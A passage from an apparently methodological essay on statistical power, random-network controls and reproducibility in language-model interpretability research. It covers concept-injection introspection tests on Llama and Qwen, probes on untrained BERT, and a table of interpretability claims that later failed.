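For 400 trials that is 0.7%, which would rule out anything close to 20%. But trials that share a concept or a strength are not independent, and the limit depends on what makes an injection succeed:

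| What determines success | Relevant n | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, with the same rate in every trial | 400 trials | 0.7% of trials |
| Only one of the five strengths can work | 80 trials | 3.7% of trials at that strength |
| Only one combination of concept, strength and format can work | 20 trials | 14% of trials with that combination |
| Each concept either works or never does | 2 concepts | 78% of concepts |

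The last row matters because Lindsey found that some concepts went unnoticed at strengths that were enough for others. If Llama could detect a fifth of all concepts, two random concepts would both fail 64% of the time. With 14 concepts, the chance that all of them fail would drop below 5%, even with far fewer than 400 trials. The zero shows that Llama rarely or never detects these two concepts under these settings. It cannot show that Llama lacks the ability, and it is not evidence for or against Lindsey's result for Claude.

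Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran 26,272 trials on the same Llama model, covering 821 concepts, eight layers and four strengths. At layer 30, the model reported an injection in 31.7% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9%. At layer 80, close to the layer used in the smaller test, it named the right concept in only 0.7%. At that rate, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also used more lenient grading than the smaller test, telling their grader to accept loosely related concepts. The two results are therefore compatible, and the choice of layer may explain much of the difference.

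The larger study only partly supports the original claim. In many layers, the models were as likely to answer yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves, which suggests a bias towards yes. When the second model, Qwen3-235B, named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. In an earlier version of their paper, they interpreted the question about another model differently, but they changed their view after further analysis.

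Results also vary between models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a document about introspection reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's. It also describes how *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma3-27B to a circuit in which some features produce "no" by default and others suppress those features. Counting successful reports could therefore miss a signal that a model contains but doesn't report.

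### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and a longer scan would not have lowered the false-positive rate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by analysing networks with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. In one example, the researchers ran 300 film reviews through an untrained copy of BERT and tested whether patterns in its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove them, as it would the salmon result.

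The same untrained network is a harder problem for probes because they predicted the reviews' sentiment from its activations with better-than-chance accuracy. That result could be a true positive, since random layers scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, and a probe can still learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. More labelled reviews would make the probe better and its lead over chance more certain, but its success would still not be evidence of what BERT learned in training.

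The paper therefore compares a trained network with 100 copies that have random weights, and calculates the p-value as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. In three experiments, the comparison changed the conclusion by different amounts:

| Information the probe looked for | Data | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, in BERT | 1,000 sentences | far better at every layer | no layer significantly better |
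| Parts of speech, in BERT | 500 sentences | better | only the middle layers better |
| Location of places, in Pythia-160M | dataset of place names | far better | better in the final layers |

In the third experiment, the probes predicted latitude and longitude. The word embeddings, the input to the model's first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did better than random ones. The model seems to have learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

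Randomising all the model's weights is a control that tests whether training mattered, and randomising all but the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. Shuffling the labels only tests whether the score could be luck. Another control suggested in the paper is to rotate the activations randomly, which is useful for claims about individual features. But it cannot test an ordinary logistic probe, because a probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights will rotate its weights to match and get the same score.

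Random features or directions are another possible control. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a probe on 20 randomly chosen active features, which serves much the same purpose as the random directions of Sadhu and colleagues. None of these controls replaces output confidence as a baseline, because a probe could easily beat every random network and still have no lift over output confidence.

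### What more data would have changed

Few documented cases show a larger sample alone overturning an interpretability claim. The test with 821 concepts comes closest, but it also changed the layers and the grading. A near example from outside interpretability is *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which studied whether compressed notes preserve how sure a speaker was about a claim. A test on ten claims found no effect, but a test on fifty new ones did. The researchers had written the fifty after seeing the first result, so they wrote sixty more and registered a failure criterion before testing them.

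More often, a larger sample repeats the first result. When a study corrupts part of a model's written reasoning, the drop in accuracy can seem to show which steps the model relies on. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that the drop often shows only where the text states the answer, since models followed an explicit wrong answer about 63% of the time. The first tests used 60 to 100 examples, and a test with 1,000 gave similar results. In the larger test, corrupting the beginning changed accuracy by 0.006 (interval −0.013 to 0.024), and corrupting the middle lowered it by 0.083. A larger version of the earlier corruption studies would have measured the misleading pattern more precisely.

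Mistakes in scoring behave the same way. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) measured how much known defects in its own evaluation changed the results. One defect changed the reference answer for 20.5% of the items. It shifted the result by −0.097 on the first sample and −0.090 on a second, so a replication with the same code would have appeared successful.

Many interpretability claims are hard to check. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine the code and data behind 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them produced by AI agents. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, often a missing package or mismatched array sizes. The standard was strict, because a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. A claim can also be true even if its code doesn't run. But some problems affected the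 results, as in one project where the code calculated a correlation on only some of the examples, and the replication got 0.72 instead of 0.66.

The cases fall into groups according to what another batch of the same kind of items would have done:

| Claim or result | Main cause of failure | More items of the same kind | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones | weak baseline, one dataset | a firmer result for that dataset | more datasets and better pooling |
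| ReDeEP detects hallucinations across RAGTruth | confound with task type | a firmer lead over chance | AUROC within each task |
| Probes detect errors on HaluEval | answers in the prompt | firmer, but still misleading | newly generated answers |
| Contrast-consistent search finds truth | many properties fit equally well | no improvement | labels and negated statements |
| Llama-3.1-405B does not notice injections | two concepts, one main layer | a lower limit for those settings only | more concepts and layers |
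| Random BERT responds to sentiment | uncorrected selection | as many false positives | correction for all the tests |
| Probes show that BERT learned sentiment | wrong comparison | a firmer lead over guessing | networks with random weights |

More data would have prevented the first and fifth failures only if it had come from new datasets or new concepts, which are the clusters in those studies. More items would also help with the weak scores in *PARALLAX*, whose test set may have had only about 31 hallucinated answers.

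For the confounded claims, the effect of more data depends on the baseline. With 450 answers, ReDeEP's AUROC of 0.733 is already about ten standard errors above chance, and with 4,500 it would be about 31 above. Those 4,500 answers would put it roughly 2.8 standard errors above the rule that flags every data-to-text answer, just enough for 80% power to detect a lift of 0.02.
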